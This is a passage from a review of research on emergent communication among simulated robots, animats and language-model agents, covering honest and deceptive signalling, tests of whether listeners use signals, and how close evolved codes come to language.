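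The robots' lights continue to give some information about where food is, partly because hiding this information becomes less useful as more robots hide it. When the light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, and others soon join any robot that flashes at the food. Selection quickly removes robots that flash there. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, so flashing at the food does a robot less harm. Eventually mutation produces robots that flash at the food about as fast as selection removes them.

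The evidence for this feedback is suggestive but not strong. Selection against flashing near the food tended to be stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual value after generation 250, robots flashed near the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, so mutation accounted for some of the signals.

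Yet the light revealed as much about the food as before, because more of the robots had gathered there. Eight robots at the food, each with its light on 12 per cent of the time, produce about as much light as one robot elsewhere with its light always on. Following the light could therefore still help a robot, even though individual robots had evolved to conceal the food.

The robots also varied greatly. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never flashed near the food, while 11.2 per cent flashed for more than half their time there. About a third avoided blue light instead of approaching it. Mitri and colleagues expect similar variety in animals whenever selection on their signals is weak. A researcher who studied only a few of these robots could easily mistake one robot's habits for those of the whole population.

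*Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) reports a similar pattern in the Lewis game. The extent to which the sender and receiver wanted the same outcomes strongly predicted how much information passed between them, with more conflict usually meaning less communication. In rare cases, however, a substantial amount still passed when they had almost no interests in common and signalling didn't lower the sender's payoff.

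### Kinship, cost and imitation

Honest signals can evolve among relatives even when the program doesn't divide agents into colonies of identical copies. In Ackley and Littman's *Altruism in the evolution of communication* (1994), speakers gained no tangible benefit from telling the truth. But agents mostly bred with others close enough to hear them, so a speaker usually helped its relatives. Communication evolved, and so did "information parasites" that exploited it.

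Tal's (1998) seminar notes on the paper describe a grid of 128 × 128 groups, each with eight short-sighted agents that had to find food and avoid predators. Without communication, an agent could score at most −12. When a random "wind" carried agents between groups, communicators that could score 26 appeared, but agents of a type that scored −12 learned to mislead them and almost wiped them out.

The result was different when agents moved only through "festivals", in which migration depended on scores. Communicators that could score 142 eventually evolved, and a single disruptive agent usually could not destroy a successful group. This probably worked like Floreano and colleagues' selection of colonies, since liars lowered the scores of their own groups. Tal notes that each version was run only once or twice, so the difference could partly be luck.

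Unrelated agents with conflicting interests may need another reason to be honest. According to the biologist Amotz Zahavi's *handicap principle*, a signal can be trustworthy because it is a burden to send. Suppose two animats want a piece of food worth 3 points, and a threat makes the other animat withdraw. If threatening takes 1 point from a strong animat and 4 from a weak one, the strong animat gains 2 points overall by threatening and the weak one loses 1. Only strong animats will threaten, so it makes sense to take threats seriously. If threatening took 1 point from both, weak animats would threaten too, and their opponents couldn't tell from a threat whether an animat was strong.

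In the 1990s, De Bourcier and Wheeler simulated animats that competed for food and signalled aggression. Each animat's signalling strategy evolved without an explicit fitness score. They varied the penalty for signalling aggression, and their results broadly fit the handicap principle.

Signals can also be honest without handicapping the sender. Williams cites work by Lachman and colleagues on sparrows, whose chest badges indicate how aggressive they are. The badge doesn't need to be a handicap, because another sparrow can challenge its owner and find out whether it is bluffing. A peahen has no such test for whether a peacock will father healthy chicks, so his tail has to handicap him before she chooses a mate.

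*Co-operative and competitive signalling* tests a theory by Krebs and Dawkins that the burden a signal places on its sender depends on whether sender and receiver share interests. When their interests conflict, senders try to manipulate receivers and receivers become harder to persuade, so signals should become more burdensome. When their interests coincide, receivers are willing to respond and signals can shrink to "conspiratorial whispers". NEC-DAC's signals place little burden on the sender, since their only drawback is that they may attract enemies.

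A deceiver can also imitate a signal that others already trust. Cope and McBurney mention spiders that attract male moths by imitating the scent of females, and harmless moths that deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic ones. Copying also works in their cooperative model, because the listener cannot tell the copy from the original signal.

Suppose a listener has to choose between two equally likely options. A quarter of the signals it hears come from an outside source that is always right, and the rest come from a speaker. If the speaker's signals are random, a listener that follows every signal is right 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it guesses. The listener therefore does better by listening, and a cooperative speaker can start copying the useful signals. But if the speaker always misleads, a listener that follows every signal is right only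 25 per cent of the time and would do better to guess. Deception can last here only while at least half of the signals are true.

Cope and McBurney add that the outside source can be too active. If listeners hardly ever hear the speaker's own signals, the speaker gets little chance to learn what those signals do.

### Why obey a command?

The problem of honesty is worse with commands, because an obedient listener lets the sender decide what the listener does, and the sender may choose the action that most benefits the sender.

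In the earlier experiments, obedience could persist because it helped the listener, as with Werner and Dyer's males, or at least did it no harm, as with Barde and colleagues' unrewarded builder. A threat, by contrast, can be a command between enemies, because the receiver has a reason to withdraw if fighting would be worse than losing the food.

The rules of NEC-DAC allow a conflict between tribe mates, because the reward for placing a brick goes to the animat that places it. Suppose B is carrying brick 3 towards the tower, and A orders B to drop it. If B obeys, A can pick up the brick, place it and earn the 10 points that B would have earned. The tribe's score is the same either way, so only B is worse off.

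NEC-DAC's training gives A no incentive to learn this trick. A's signal network learns from listeners' feedback, so A's own 10 points do not reinforce the order. B earns nothing by dropping the brick away from the tower, so it has no reward to report. Williams acknowledges that the apparent altruism of these signals results from this second system of rewards. He considers it a plausible model of signals in nature, where animals can also share interests, but here the program creates the shared interest.

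Listeners also can do little to protect themselves. The networks' inputs don't include the commands an animat hears, because the program applies the obedience multiplier after the action network produces its outputs. If B loses by obeying orders to drop bricks, it can learn to drop bricks less often in similar situations, but it can't learn to keep them only when it hears the order. It also can't recognise A and ignore only A's orders.

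NEC-DAC's tribes compete, but its results don't show whether commands would persist if the animats that give them and those that obey had conflicting interests. To test this, an experimenter could train each caller's signal network on the caller's own score and let listeners learn whose orders to follow. Williams suggests a further variation in which callers check whether listeners have obeyed and punish those that haven't. Orders would then work partly as threats, and a listener might obey even when it would have done better if nobody had given the order.

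## How can one tell whether signals change what a group achieves?

A population can signal constantly and gain nothing from it. Researchers often begin by checking which signals a trained population uses in which situations, and they usually find a pattern. The pattern is evidence that senders respond to their surroundings, but the other agents may still ignore the signals.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that at least one message would make the receiver behave differently than it does after a blank one.

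An agent's signals can carry information even if its partner ignores them. Suppose food is near half the time, and an agent calls nine times in ten when food is near and one time in ten when it isn't. The call then carries about 0.53 bits of information about food. Suppose also that its neighbour's controller gives the call a weight of 0 and low energy a weight of 2, with a constant of −1. The neighbour then walks when its energy is low, and removing the calls would not change its movements.

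### Signalling to nobody

Lowe and colleagues found this in trained networks. Two agents played a game in which each chose an act, and each agent had a payoff table that set its reward for every pair of acts. Both agents could see both tables, which changed every round. Before acting, each sent the other a symbol.

After training, the symbols partly revealed which act the sender was about to choose. Lowe and colleagues measured this with *speaker consistency*, the information that an agent's symbol carries about its own next act, which is 0 if it carries none. They then trained new agents under three other conditions:

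| Training | 2 acts each | 4 acts each | 8 acts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Program never trains the choice of symbol | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for acts and symbols | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Agents signalled their intentions just as clearly when nobody could receive their symbols. Their rewards hardly changed either, averaging 1.43 with ordinary messages and 1.42 with random ones in the smallest game.

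Symbols varied with acts because the network computed both from the same hidden units. In learning to choose an act, the network learned to group situations by the act they called for, so even untrained symbol outputs tended to produce different symbols before different acts. Receivers had little to gain from the symbols, because the payoff tables let them predict their partner's act about as well without the symbol as with it. The game did not meet MacLennan's condition that some agents must perceive what others cannot.

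NEC-DAC has a separate signal network that receives the chosen act as an input, so even before learning, an animat's signals may vary somewhat with what it is about to do. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that agents in several studies settled on strategies that did not rely on messages, even when they seemed to be communicating.

### From correlation to intervention

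The weakest test of listening compares the messages an agent receives with what it does next. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a classifier to predict agents' actions from the messages they received, and treated better predictions as a sign of stronger listening. But if two hunters see the same prey and both turn toward it while one signals the direction, the signal predicts the other hunter's turn perfectly even if that hunter cannot hear it.

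A correlation between messages and acts can also miss cases where the receiver uses the messages. Lowe and colleagues describe a measure that counts how often each message occurs with each of the receiver's acts, averaged over all situations. Suppose one agent always announces its next act truthfully and the other chooses the best response. The best response depends on the payoffs, which vary between rounds, so over many rounds the same announcement leads to each act equally often, and the measure is zero. The measure would detect commands, which favour the same act in every situation, but it can miss reports.

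Switching signals off is a stronger test because the experimenter changes something. If agents can only send and receive messages, success at the task is good evidence of communication. If they can also move and build, researchers need to compare groups with and without signals.

Removing signals only after training can mislead, because a network may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. For example, Montes-Gonzalez's e-pucks with a beacon lost most of their score when he switched it off, although they had scored only slightly more than the team that evolved to search without signals.

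Lowe and colleagues recommend training some agents with a channel and others without one from the start. If the first group does better, its agents are probably using the channel. If the groups do equally well, the agents with a channel may still be communicating, because those without one may have found another way to coordinate.

Switching signals off can also remove more than information. In *Jevolution*, Huang, Hooda and Gupta (2026) simulated rabbits and wolves controlled by a ready-made decision model. The rabbits could send signals such as "danger" and "food", whose meanings the programmers had fixed. The experiment used six pairs of 90-second runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same state, but only one had signals on. With signals on, the average rabbit population was lower by about 1 per cent of its starting size, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −8 to 6 per cent, so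 signals could have either raised or lowered the population.

Switching signals off in this world also removed the energy rabbits used for signalling and some of the choices that signals offered them. A useful warning could therefore have saved rabbits while the energy used to send it cancelled the gain. Huang and colleagues also distinguish sending a message, being exposed to it and being influenced by it. With signals on, 31 per cent of the rabbits' recorded observations included a message, but this doesn't show that the rabbits acted on any message.

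Scrambling messages separates the effect of their content from the effects of having a channel. Agents send as many messages as before and incur the same penalty for sending them, but what arrives no longer depends on what the sender chose. Lowe and colleagues scrambled messages throughout training, so receivers could learn to ignore them. Scrambling only after training is a harsher test, because a receiver that still follows its orders may do worse than one that gets none. Delivering real messages from other moments is better than drawing symbols at random, because receivers still get a familiar mix of messages.

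The most direct test of listening is to replace the sender's signal with a chosen one, keep everything else the same, and watch the receiver. Lowe and colleagues did this in 1,000 test games by calculating how the receiver's choices would change with each possible symbol, much as in the influence reward. Changing the symbol made practically no difference in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

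Biologists do the same with *playback*. Huang and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys. No predator was present, but different calls produced different defensive responses, so the monkeys must have been responding to the calls.

### Luring a neighbour with a false signal

*Emergent Behaviors from a Large-Scale Life Simulation* includes a small playback experiment. In the simulation, up to 2,000 "cells", each with its own recurrent network, feed, attack and mate. The first networks have random weights, and offspring inherit an average of their parents' weights with random changes. A cell can detect its two nearest neighbours within a limited range. The cells have signals for mating, attacking and feeding, and a free message with no set meaning.

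The experimenter fixed one cell in place and left a neighbour free to move. When the fixed cell was made to signal "attack", the neighbour went around it to reach some food. When it was made to signal "feed", the neighbour approached it as though there were food there. The cells and their starting positions were the same both times, so the signal probably caused the different paths.

This is good evidence that one cell responded to its neighbour's signals in one situation, but weak evidence about the population. The experimenter tried each signal once, both times with the same two cells, and other cells might react differently. There was no trial without a forced signal for comparison, so we can't tell whether "feed" attracted the neighbour, "attack" repelled it, or both. The experimenter did not test the free messages this way because their effects depend on the situation and the species.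 A stronger experiment would use many randomly chosen pairs and starting positions, include silent trials, and count the responses.

"Feed" may also have begun as a cue. A cell has to switch on its feeding output to eat, so neighbours could have evolved to approach feeding cells even if no cell gained from attracting them. The experiment doesn't measure whether responding to signals helps cells survive.

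The definition of positive listening requires less than this, since a single message that changes a receiver's behaviour is enough. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter versions. *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a looser definition that also counts an agent that processes a message and then disregards it.

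### Which of NEC-DAC's signals helped?

Williams tested the effect of signals in NEC-DAC's contests by giving each tribe only about half of them. Tribes learned with that half from the start, so they never suddenly lost signals they had learned to use. Because the signals were assigned at random, a tribe's ability could not determine which ones it had.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* divides the average score of tribes that had a given signal by the average score of all tribes under the same authority rule, for each signal and each of three rules. The first three columns below come from contests between tribes with different rules, and the last column comes from contests in which both tribes used the age rule. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

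| Signal | Everyone commands | Merit | Age | Age v. age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command: go to friendly tower | 1.22* | 1.12* | 1.07* | 1.09* |
| Command: drop brick | 1.06 | 1.17* | 1.11* | 1.09* |
| Command: explore | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Tower height | 0.89* | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Brick 4 location | 0.91* | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

These ratios understate the differences, because the average for all tribes includes those that had the signal. If exactly half the tribes had it, a ratio of 1.22 means the other half averaged 0.78, so the signal raised a tribe's score by about 56 per cent. A ratio of 1.07 means an increase of about 15 per cent.

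The first three columns of the full table contain 51 comparisons, one for each of 17 signals under each of three rules. Seven have p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce two or three, and two of the seven are for signals that seemed to hurt. Without "go to friendly tower" and "drop brick", 45 comparisons remain, and only the two seemingly harmful ones have p-values below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. Williams could not explain why the tower-height and brick 4 signals did badly when everyone could command, but those results may be due to chance.

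The evidence for the other two signals is much stronger. They helped under more than one rule, and they were again the two most useful signals when age-rule tribes competed with each other. Williams suggests this is because going to the tower and dropping a brick lead most directly to the reward, whereas the benefit of fetching is spread over five separate commands.

Williams argues that the evidence is stronger than one would expect from the number of contests, because each contest contains 50 overlapping sets of animats. But a tribe keeps the same signals throughout a contest, so these sets are not 50 independent tests of a signal.

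Across 454 tribes, the correlation between a tribe's number of signals and its score was 0.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Williams concludes that a wider choice of signals helps even though no single signal is decisive. But the two useful commands could explain most of this correlation, because tribes with more signals were more likely to have them.

If the program enables each of 17 signals independently with a probability of one half, the correlation between the number of enabled signals and the score should be the sum of the signals' separate correlations divided by √17. In the age-rule contests, the correlations were 0.34 for "go to friendly tower" and 0.41 for "drop brick". These two would produce a correlation of 0.75 / 4.12, or about 0.18. All 17 would produce 0.25, so the other 15 add only about 0.07. The predicted 0.25 is close to the 0.24 that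 Williams reports for those contests.

Every tribe could stay silent, so the ratio for silence is 1.00 by definition. Silence therefore cannot be a control in this comparison, although Williams describes it as one. A better control would be for the program to give a random half of the tribes a signal that had no effect.

### Does it matter what the commands say?

Williams describes no experiment that scrambled the commands, so one can't tell how much of the benefit came from well-chosen commands and how much from the agents being prompted to vary their behaviour.

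The obedience multiplier in NEC-DAC practically guarantees positive listening, but it is less clear that callers adapt their commands to the situation. For example, an animat with the median score sent "drop brick" as 94 of its last 100 signals. Lowe and colleagues raise the opposite doubt about their agents.

The highest scorer varied its signals more, with 46 orders to go to the tower and 39 to drop a brick in its last 100 signals. Williams notes that it once gave the orders to fetch brick 1, go to the tower and drop the brick in succession, though not all to the same animat. This sequence is weak evidence of a plan, because the highest scorer gave three fetching orders among those 100 signals. If its other signals came in random order, the chance that "go to the tower" and then "drop brick" would follow at least one of the three is about 45 per cent.

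Newcomers that began by acting at random gained little more from commands, which gives some support to the idea that commands work as prompts. But the choice of act also seems to matter, because an order to explore didn't help as much as an order to drop a brick. Callers may still need no sense of timing, and a steady stream of orders to go to the tower and drop bricks might teach newcomers just as well.

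A scrambled trial could settle this by delivering a tribe's own commands in shuffled order, so that listeners receive the same number of each command but at the wrong moments. If callers choose their moments well, a tribe with ordinary commands should outperform the shuffled tribe. If commands help whatever their timing, the shuffled tribe should outperform a tribe with an obedience multiplier of 1.

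### Reading an evolved code

Researchers who study emergent signals also have to find out what each one means. In the large life simulation, the experimenter clustered the free messages sent at one moment. This shows which messages resemble each other, but not what they refer to or how receivers respond to them.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate part of the work. Their agents played a Lewis game with images. A speaker saw an image and sent a sequence of symbols, and a listener had to pick that image out of a set. To find the code, the program goes through four steps:

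1. It groups the messages by a property of the image, such as the shape on the left.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. It records symbols that vary together as a combination.
4. It discards positions where the symbol is the same in every group, since these cannot distinguish one image from another.

One set of images showed two shapes in various arrangements. In one version of the experiment, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed, and the other three carried some information about the shapes. For example, all three were symbol 10 when both shapes were filled but different, though one couldn't tell from the message which was which. The program found no rule for how the shapes were arranged.

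The listeners in that version chose the right image only 24 per cent of the time. With a second set of images, made from photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, but the messages had almost no systematic relation to the properties the researchers had listed. The program still found between 12 and 25 rules for each speaker. For one speaker, each rule matched a whole sequence of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding. The method therefore gave its clearest account of a code that worked poorly, and the successful listeners may have relied on features of the photographs that nobody had listed.

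Some of the regularity in the first set also comes from the analysis. When a speaker used several messages for the same combination of shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any that made up less than 15 per cent of the total. The rules describe the speaker's usual code, but a listener also has to deal with the rare messages that were dropped.

Rule extraction tests positive signalling, because it uses only the speakers' messages and the images. Playback could test whether listeners respond to those messages. An experimenter could insert a symbol that seems to mean "filled" into otherwise identical messages and see whether listeners become more likely to choose images with filled shapes. With animats, playing a signal to many receivers in different situations could also help to tell a command from a report. The experimenter could then repeat the trials with the signal scrambled throughout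 training and compare the groups' scores, which would show whether the signal's content helps the group.

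## How far are these signals from language?

A signal can help a group and still lack most features of a language. In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Williams lists seven features that would bring NEC-DAC closer to language: grounding, creativity, arbitrariness, phrase structure, negation, recursive semantics and syntax. He doesn't define or test for them. The list should also include talking about absent things and learning a code from others, which are both marks of human language.

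### Arbitrariness and grounding

A sign is *arbitrary* if nothing in its form ties it to what it stands for. Williams borrows a classification from the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, in which an icon resembles its object, an index has a physical link to it, and a symbol has only an arbitrary link. He calls all of NEC-DAC's signals symbolic, but he also lists arbitrariness as a missing feature. Both statements can be true, because the number that stands for "fetch brick 3" in the program looks nothing like a brick, but no tribe could have settled on a different number.

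A convention is arbitrary in the stronger sense that another population might have adopted a different one. Werner and Dyer's mate-finding animats had such conventions, since separate groups used different sounds for the same turn. Quinn's robots did not, because one robot made the other reverse by driving up close, and only closeness could trigger that response.

A signal is *grounded* for an agent if the agent's own perception and action connect it to the world. Werner and Dyer's sounds were grounded, because the female's network produced them from what it saw and the male's network turned them into steps. When a NEC-DAC animat hears "fetch brick 3", the program raises one of the animat's outputs. If the animat then chooses to fetch, a ready-made routine looks up the nearest brick 3 it knows of. The animat learns what reward fetching brings, but never has to work out what the signal refers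 to. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), by contrast, the researchers supply made-up words and the agents learn from examples which things each word applies to.

### Things out of sight

Linguists call reference to absent things *displacement*. NEC-DAC has a built-in version of it. Each animat keeps a map of 32 × 32 squares, on which it records the bricks it sees. A record starts with a value of 1,000 and loses about 2.5 in each think cycle, so the animat remembers a brick for about 400 cycles, or 14 minutes of simulated time, in which it could walk more than nine times the width of the world. If the location signals are reports, as Williams describes them in one of his two accounts, an animat can tell a listener the position of a brick that neither of them can see.

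The tower-height signal even refers to the past. The sender passes on the height it last saw and the time it saw it, and the listener keeps the more recent observation. For example, a listener that saw the enemy tower at height 1 at time 3 will accept a height of 2 from time 5. But the program attaches the time and makes the comparison, so the animats don't learn to do either.

The foraging agents in *From Grunts to Lexicons* had to develop displacement themselves. Each agent needed to tell its partner where and when it had seen an item, and trained pairs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet an agent failed when the researchers paired it with a copy of itself, apparently because it understood its partner's messages but not its own.

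People can normally say whatever they can understand, a property that the linguist Charles Hockett called *interchangeability*. Rawal and colleagues' predators also lacked it at first, because each sent one set of commands and obeyed another.

### Combining parts, and saying no

Speakers of a language can build new messages from familiar parts, which is probably what Williams means by creativity. NEC-DAC's signals have no such parts. Their English names, such as "fetch brick 3", "fetch brick 4" and "brick 3 location", share words, but each signal is a separate output of the network, and nothing in its form relates it to the others.

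The five fetching commands and five location signals use ten outputs. A code with one part for "fetch", one for "location" and five for the bricks would need only seven. Adding a part for "guard" would create five new messages, and a listener could understand "guard brick 3" on first hearing. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents came close to this by combining symbols for an agent, a landmark and an act. Kottur and colleagues' agents could combine answers about new objects, but only when they had few symbols and the answerer had no memory.

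Recursion puts one message inside another, as in "tell C to fetch brick 4". NEC-DAC has a command for every act except waiting, but signalling doesn't count as an act. An animat therefore can't order a tribe mate to pass on an order or to ask a question.

*Negation* turns a message into a denial or a prohibition. A single sign for "not" would add a ban to match each of NEC-DAC's 11 commands. The programmer could make the sign divide the listener's output by six instead of multiplying it, which would cut a 10 per cent chance of fetching to about 2 per cent. Williams's tribes with an obedience multiplier of 0 could forbid acts but no longer command them, so they couldn't choose between "fetch" and "don't fetch".

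None of the emergent codes in the earlier experiments contains a negation. Some of Floreano and colleagues' robots flashed near poison, but the flash was a complete warning that they couldn't attach to any other message, even though we might translate it as "no food here". A population probably needs to combine signals before a sign for "not" is useful.

### Picking up a code from others

NEC-DAC's newcomers learn from their elders which acts benefit them, but the program gives them their signalling code at birth. In Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues' *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents learn the signalling code from each other. They have no training in human language, and each uses one network both to speak and to listen.

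In each round, two members of the population see the same small scene, such as three colours. The speaker sends one symbol for a target, and the listener has to point to the target. The speaker's network scores how well every symbol fits every object, then favours symbols that fit the target better than they fit the rest. Suppose the target is red and the only other object is orange. One symbol scores 2.0 for red and 1.8 for orange, and another scores 1.5 for red and 0.2 for orange. The speaker will tend to send the second symbol. It fits red less well, but the gap between its two scores is 1.3 instead of 0.2.

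When a round succeeds, the speaker becomes more likely to use the symbol again. The listener learns from every round, even a failed one, because the program shows it the target after a mistake. It learns to connect the symbol with the target and becomes more likely to choose that symbol when it speaks about such a scene. This imitation spreads the symbol beyond the pair that first used it.

Toquebiau and colleagues measured agreement as the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. If eight agents out of ten use one symbol and two use another, that probability is 58/90, or about 64 per cent. Even large populations converged on shared symbols, and the more they agreed, the easier their code was to learn.

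This supports one explanation Marocco and colleagues gave for why their robot arms failed to keep a code, that arms listening to a whole generation heard inconsistent signals. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents also hear many speakers, but they imitate what they hear and find out what it referred to. But the programmers built in the imitation, so the experiment shows what imitation can do, not how it arises. Each message is a single symbol for an object, so these agents develop names rather than commands.

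### What a two-step plan would need

NEC-DAC's signals also limit how closely animats can work together. Suppose brick 4 lies beside an enemy, E. Animat A would benefit if tribe mate B attacked E and tribe mate C then took the brick before E recovered.

| What the animats lack | What goes wrong with the plan |
|---|---|
| A choice of listener | A's orders go to its nearest tribe mate, so A can't command C while B is closer. |
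| Recognition of individuals | If B and C change places a few times, A can't tell which one it ordered to attack. |
| More than one order per think cycle | A has to order the attack and the fetching separately, and can't make one depend on the other. |
| Named targets | B attacks whichever enemy it has targeted itself, and C goes to the nearest brick 4 it knows of. |
| Stated goals | If E walks away, B has no means of knowing that the attack is now pointless. |
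| Reasons for refusing | If C is already carrying brick 3, it can ignore the order but can't explain why. |
| Punishment | If C would earn more by doing something else, A can't make disobedience less attractive. |

The timing is particularly difficult. If E loses the fight, it waits an extra five seconds before its next decision, and C can walk only about 115 units in that time. A's second order comes about two seconds after its first, and C can act on it only at its next decision. A could order C to set off early, but C might then arrive before B has attacked, and A has no command to make C wait.

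Even if both orders reach the right animats, the plan will usually fail. If B and C each have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right act unprompted, an obedience multiplier of 6 raises that to 40 per cent, and both will obey 16 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent without orders. If C refuses, A gets no feedback from it, because only animats that obey send feedback. A person in C's position could rescue the plan by answering "I'm already carrying brick 3". A would then know to find someone else.

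Williams suggests several remedies, including letting animats choose their listeners and targets, and letting them send signals about goals. Names for individuals and places would solve part of the problem, and Mordatch and Abbeel's agents developed symbols for both. But "when E is down, fetch the brick beside it" combines a condition, an order and a description, so agents would need something closer to grammar to express it.

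### Can a signal with a fixed effect mean anything?

Signals can have meaning without belonging to a language. Vervet monkeys, for example, don't need grammar to respond to each other's alarm calls.

Zubek and colleagues argue that meaning includes a signal's influence on action as well as its links to objects. They quote Warren Weaver, a founder of information theory, who took communication to include "all of the procedures by which one mind may affect another". They also use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who asks an assistant for stones. An animat that orders another to fetch brick 3 does much the same, so on this view the order has a meaning.

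A critic can reply that Wittgenstein's assistant has to learn what the builder's words are for, and may get them wrong. A NEC-DAC listener can't mistake "fetch brick 3" for "fetch brick 4", because the program applies the command's effect after the listener's network has finished running. A tribe also can't start using the signal for something else, because Williams decided what it would do, so the animats seem to mean nothing by it. By contrast, a monkey's response to an alarm call comes from its own nervous system. Huang and colleagues likewise warn against treating text symbols in a simulation as equivalent to natural signals because of the vervet experiments.

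The critic is right about NEC-DAC's listeners but less convincing about its callers. If Williams had swapped the effects of "fetch brick 3" and "drop brick" before a run began, listeners' feedback would have trained callers to send "drop brick" where they now send "fetch brick 3". Callers therefore learn to use a signal for its effect on others, though they can't change that effect. This resembles the game that Barrett and Skyrms call sensory manipulation, in which only the sender adapts. A convention also needs listeners who could have come to respond differently.

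### Agents that start with a human language

Agents that run on large language models start with a vocabulary, a grammar and a knowledge of how people converse. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracks the names such agents coined in about 2.6 million messages. Nearly 45,000 agents or accounts wrote these messages, some on a public social network and the rest in 40 grid worlds and eight simulated towns. They coined many names, but few caught on. The agents most likely to adopt a name were those close to the agent that coined it, and shorter names caught on more often in the towns and on the social network. Most names that crossed a town within hours were for tools and proposals.

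Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, gives examples of expressions that agents invented in an experiment called Emergence World. One group called independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in a different world used "the ledger remembers" to warn that others would hold someone's earlier behaviour against them. Nobody had told the agents to do this or rewarded them for it.

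Agents can share a word without agreeing on its meaning. On MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, more than 521 agents took up the word "crustafarian" for followers of a religion that agents had founded there. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) finds that words can last there without their meanings becoming fixed.

A shared name may also not be arbitrary. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues, agents from a group of 24 were paired, and each picked one of ten names, gaining 100 points if the two matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Groups agreed on a name, which varied from run to run, but some names came up more often than others. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) treats variation between runs as one criterion for a real convention.

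Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups can fail to meet the criterion. Interaction can strengthen, create or reverse the models' preferences, and above a certain group size every run ends with the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the outcome depends on the model's leanings, not on the group's history. The study of 2.6 million messages includes follow-up experiments that meet the criterion, since independent populations chose different labels for objects with no distinguishing features.

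In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied how agents change a language when the length of their messages is limited. An observer could see a sick alien's symptoms and treat it, but only a specialist could look up the treatment, so the observer sent reports and the specialist sent commands. With 2,000 characters per round, the strongest models kept to English and succeeded 92 per cent of the time. With 150 characters, they generally failed. Discussing their code between rounds helped, but they still failed more than half the time.

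The pairs that had both the tight limit and the discussions developed compact codes. In one run, "@L12gA" meant a gentle 12-second tone at all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. To test whether such codes had reusable parts, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked one agent to encode messages the pair had never used and the other to decode them. The three strongest models all managed this at least some of the time, so their codes were more than lists of memorised abbreviations.

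The researchers then replaced the observer with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions about the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, though some codes were much easier to learn than others. One newcomer succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds, compared with 85 per cent for the original pair, while another succeeded in 55 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for its original pair. A weaker model that never developed a code of its own could partly learn one from a stronger model.

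Newcomers also asked what parts of the code meant, with messages such as "P7?", but less often when they could work out an expression from its parts. NEC-DAC's animats have no way to send such queries about the code itself. The team therefore used reports, commands and queries together, a combination that Chen considers underexplored. But the models could already report, command and ask, and they could use English to agree on their codes.

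Other experiments with language models also don't show how communication begins. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, limited agents to meaningless letters in a Lewis signalling game, but told the sender to develop consistent conventions and the receiver to learn them. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), groups of five agents had a message board but weren't told to use it. Stronger models tended to post more. So agents may choose to communicate without being told to, but in this experiment their readers could understand the messages from the start.

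Studies like these can show how a code changes under pressure, how it spreads and what newcomers can learn from hearing it, but not how a population gets past the bootstrap problem. Language models already treat messages as meaningful, whereas the first females in Werner and Dyer's simulation signalled to listeners that did not.
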